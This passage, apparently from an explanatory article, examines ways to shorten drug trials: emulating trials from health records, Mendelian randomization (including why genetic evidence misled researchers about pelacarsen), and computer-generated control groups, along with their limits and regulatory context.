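On average, the emulations and trials gave almost the same effect, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The emulated ratio was within 20% of the trial's in 59% of comparisons. If a drug's true hazard ratio is 0.85, a 20% error could put it at 0.68, which would suggest a large benefit, or at 1.02, which would suggest none. Trials also have chance errors, so some of the disagreement would remain even if emulation were perfect.

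Sometimes the patients in the records differed from those in the trial. Two emulations used data on US military veterans, 98.8% of them men, to copy trials in which 66% of the patients were men, and both disagreed with the trials by more than chance would explain. Heyard and colleagues reanalysed RCT-DUPLICATE and found that disagreement was more common when treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it, or when patients in the trial had to stop an earlier medicine. Disagreement was also more common when the drug took a long time to work.

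That last finding is a problem for anyone hoping to avoid a long trial. People in a trial usually keep taking their medicine because staff remind them and check. In ordinary care, many stop after a few months, before a slow drug has had time to help. Wang and colleagues also found worse agreement for drugs with delayed effects, but only 8 of their 106 comparisons involved such drugs, so researchers know less about how well emulation works for long trials than for short ones.

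#### Knowing the answer beforehand

In Wang and colleagues' review, researchers made the emulations after the trials' results were published. They could have adjusted their methods, perhaps without meaning to, until their results matched those of the trials. Only 35% of the studies had a publicly registered plan. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* notes that RCT-DUPLICATE also included some trials that were still running. Emulating a running trial is a fairer test if the researchers fix their analysis before the trial's results are published.

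Older studies that came before the trials did much worse. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 comparisons by Hemkens and colleagues, in which studies of routine health data overestimated the survival benefit by about 31%. Those studies did not necessarily follow a trial's rules, so careful emulations might do better. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 earlier reviews and found little difference on average between observational studies and trials. But in 17.6% of comparisons, the two differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

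Emulation is probably most useful for extending an existing trial. If researchers can reproduce a trial's result in health records, they have some reason to trust the same method for patients the trial left out, such as pregnant women or people with several diseases. They could also follow patients for longer than the trial did. For a drug that has been on sale for 20 years, this could save most of a 20-year wait, though researchers would have no trial result to check the later years against.

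### A trial that began at conception

Each parent passes on one of two copies of most genes, and chance largely decides which. Mendelian randomization uses this chance inheritance in place of random assignment. For instance, some people inherit a variant that slightly lowers their LDL cholesterol, which evolocumab also lowers. Researchers can compare how often people with and without the variant develop heart disease, and so learn about the effects of decades of lower cholesterol without running a trial for that long.

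The method depends on three assumptions:

- The variant really changes the thing of interest, in this case LDL cholesterol.
- People with and without the variant do not differ in other causes of the disease. This can fail if the variant is more common in a population that also eats differently.
- The variant affects the disease only through the thing of interest.

Researchers can confirm the first assumption with genetic data, but they can only partly check the others. The third assumption, that the variant's whole effect passes through cholesterol, resembles Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint. Many genes affect more than one trait, so researchers usually look for agreement among several variants that lower cholesterol in different ways.

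The basic calculation divides one effect by another:

Effect of 1 unit less cholesterol on ln(risk) = variant's effect on ln(risk) ÷ units of cholesterol it removes

Suppose a variant lowers LDL cholesterol by 0.1 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and the risk of heart disease by 7.6%. The risk ratio is then 0.924, and its natural logarithm is −0.079. Dividing by 0.1 gives −0.79 per mmol/L, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.45, so a lifelong reduction of 1 mmol/L would cut the risk by about 55%.

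Ference and colleagues reported almost exactly this figure in 2012, using nine variants and data from more than 312,000 people. Statin trials suggest a much smaller effect. In 2010 an international group pooled these trials and found that lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L prevented about 22% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events over roughly five years. The lifelong effect is about three times as large on the logarithmic scale, though the two analyses counted slightly different events.

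Both results can be correct. Cholesterol builds up in the artery wall over decades, so a person who has had less of it since birth reaches 60 with cleaner arteries, while a person who starts a statin at 60 already has the damage. The genetic result would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit seen in a five-year trial. The trial might underestimate the benefit of starting treatment at 30, but the genetic result cannot show how much of the lifelong benefit a person would get by starting at that age.

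#### Why the genes misled researchers about pelacarsen

People with genetically high lipoprotein(a) have more heart attacks, which was a main reason to expect pelacarsen to work. In the lecture *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, Blaha (2026) cited estimates that patients would need a reduction of 66 to 90 milligrams per decilitre to cut their risk by about 20%. He gave the lecture in June 2026, three months before Novartis announced the result. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a) by 78%, so a patient who started at 100 would get a reduction of 78, which is within that range, but one who started at 70, the trial's minimum, would get a reduction of only about 55.

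The trial found no sign of a benefit. DocCheck's *Lipoprotein(a)* (2026) reports that after a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on the drug and 12.1% of those on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.90 to 1.15 based on about 1,020 events, so a 20% reduction is unlikely. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, said in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) that he was "shocked".

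The cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde, quoted in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), thinks the treatment came too late. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why lowering LDL cholesterol still helps people whose arteries are already damaged.

The third assumption may have failed instead. The variants that raise lipoprotein(a) most also tend to make the particle smaller. If small particles do more harm than large ones, some of the risk that researchers attributed to the amount of lipoprotein(a) may come from its size. Pelacarsen reduces the number of particles the liver makes but does not change their inherited size. Lovetrue's explanation for the failed simulation is consistent with this. European Biotechnology's *Novartis’ Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* adds that patients may need an even larger reduction, and says it is unresolved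 whether lipoprotein(a) is the wrong target.

#### Side effects that no gene can reveal

A genetic variant can imitate a drug's effect on its target, so genetic studies can warn of harm that comes from blocking the target. For example, people with variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block have a slightly higher risk of diabetes, and so do people who take statins. But a new molecule may also affect other parts of the body, damage the liver or trigger an allergy, and genetic studies can't predict these effects because no variant imitates the molecule itself.

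Torcetrapib, a drug that Pfizer developed to raise "good" cholesterol, shows how serious such an effect can be. It blocked a protein called CETP, but it also raised blood pressure by a route that did not involve CETP. People with genetic variants that weaken CETP do not have unusual blood pressure, so even a perfect genetic study of CETP could not have predicted the rise. Pfizer stopped its trial of about 15,000 people in 2006. In the final count, 93 people on the drug and 59 on placebo had died.

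### Borrowed years

These methods save time only when the exposure researchers want to study, or one very like it, has already happened and been recorded.

| Method | Where the years come from | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial | Earlier trials and experiments on similar drugs | A drug that acts in a new way |
| Trial emulation | Patients who have already taken the drug | A drug that is not yet on sale |
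| Mendelian randomization | People who have lived with a variant since conception | A molecule's other effects, or treatment that starts late |

Researchers have decades of records on metformin, the drug in the planned TAME trial of ageing, but most people who take it have diabetes, and TAME would enrol people who don't. To emulate the trial, researchers would need records from many people without diabetes who took metformin for years, and few doctors prescribe it to them. Analysing more records from diabetic patients would not make up for that shortage.

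The first drug against a newly discovered cause of ageing would have no patient records. Researchers might find a genetic variant that affects the same target, and they could simulate the drug from animal data, but they would still have to follow the first people to take it for the full period being studied. The old fields around Cedar Creek have the same limitation, since they can show how land recovers from ploughing but not from a chemical that nobody has used yet.

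### Computer-generated control groups

Regulators are more willing to accept predictions that support a trial than predictions that replace it. The safest use leaves the randomisation in place. Before the trial starts, a model predicts how each participant would fare on placebo, and the researchers adjust for these predictions when they compare the groups. The saving is roughly:

Patients needed with predictions = patients needed without them × (1 − R²)

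R² is the share of the variation between patients that the model predicts. If it is 0.25, a trial that would have needed 1,000 people needs only 750. A useless model does not reduce the number needed, but it does not bias the result towards either group, because patients were assigned to the drug at random. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind for trials whose main outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a score on a memory test. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) proposes a similar method that uses predictions from language models, which can also use written information about participants.

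Giving everyone the drug and comparing them with a control group from outside the trial is riskier. *Real‐World Data and Real‐World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making* explains that researchers increasingly build such groups from health records, especially for serious and rare diseases in which a randomised trial would be unethical or impossible. US rules usually reserve comparisons with past patients for special circumstances, such as a disease with high and predictable mortality, where doctors know what would have happened without the drug.

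Heart disease is much less predictable, and a small error in a simulated placebo group could lead regulators to approve a useless drug. Suppose Novartis had replaced the placebo group in its pelacarsen trial with a computer model, and the model had predicted events in 14% of patients instead of the true 12.1%. The 12.3% rate among the roughly 4,200 people on pelacarsen would then have looked like a 12% reduction, and the difference would have been highly statistically significant if the researchers had treated the prediction as exact. Errors of this size are realistic because care improves over time and people who volunteer for trials differ from other patients.

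A computer-generated control group would not have made the trial much shorter, either. It would have spared thousands of people a placebo and roughly halved recruitment, but it would still have taken years to see whether patients on pelacarsen had fewer heart attacks. Only a simulation of both groups removes that wait. In October 2026 a US health official told Reuters that new government initiatives could help create a path for using predictive AI in drug development, so companies did not yet have an established route for such evidence.

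In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that the FDA should match the evidence it demands to the uncertainty that remains. For a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory tests can settle so much that another efficacy trial may add little. For an Alzheimer's drug whose target nobody has tested in people, they would insist on a real trial, however strongly the algorithm predicts success. They also want developers to check any model used for approval against what happened to real patients, not only against other models.
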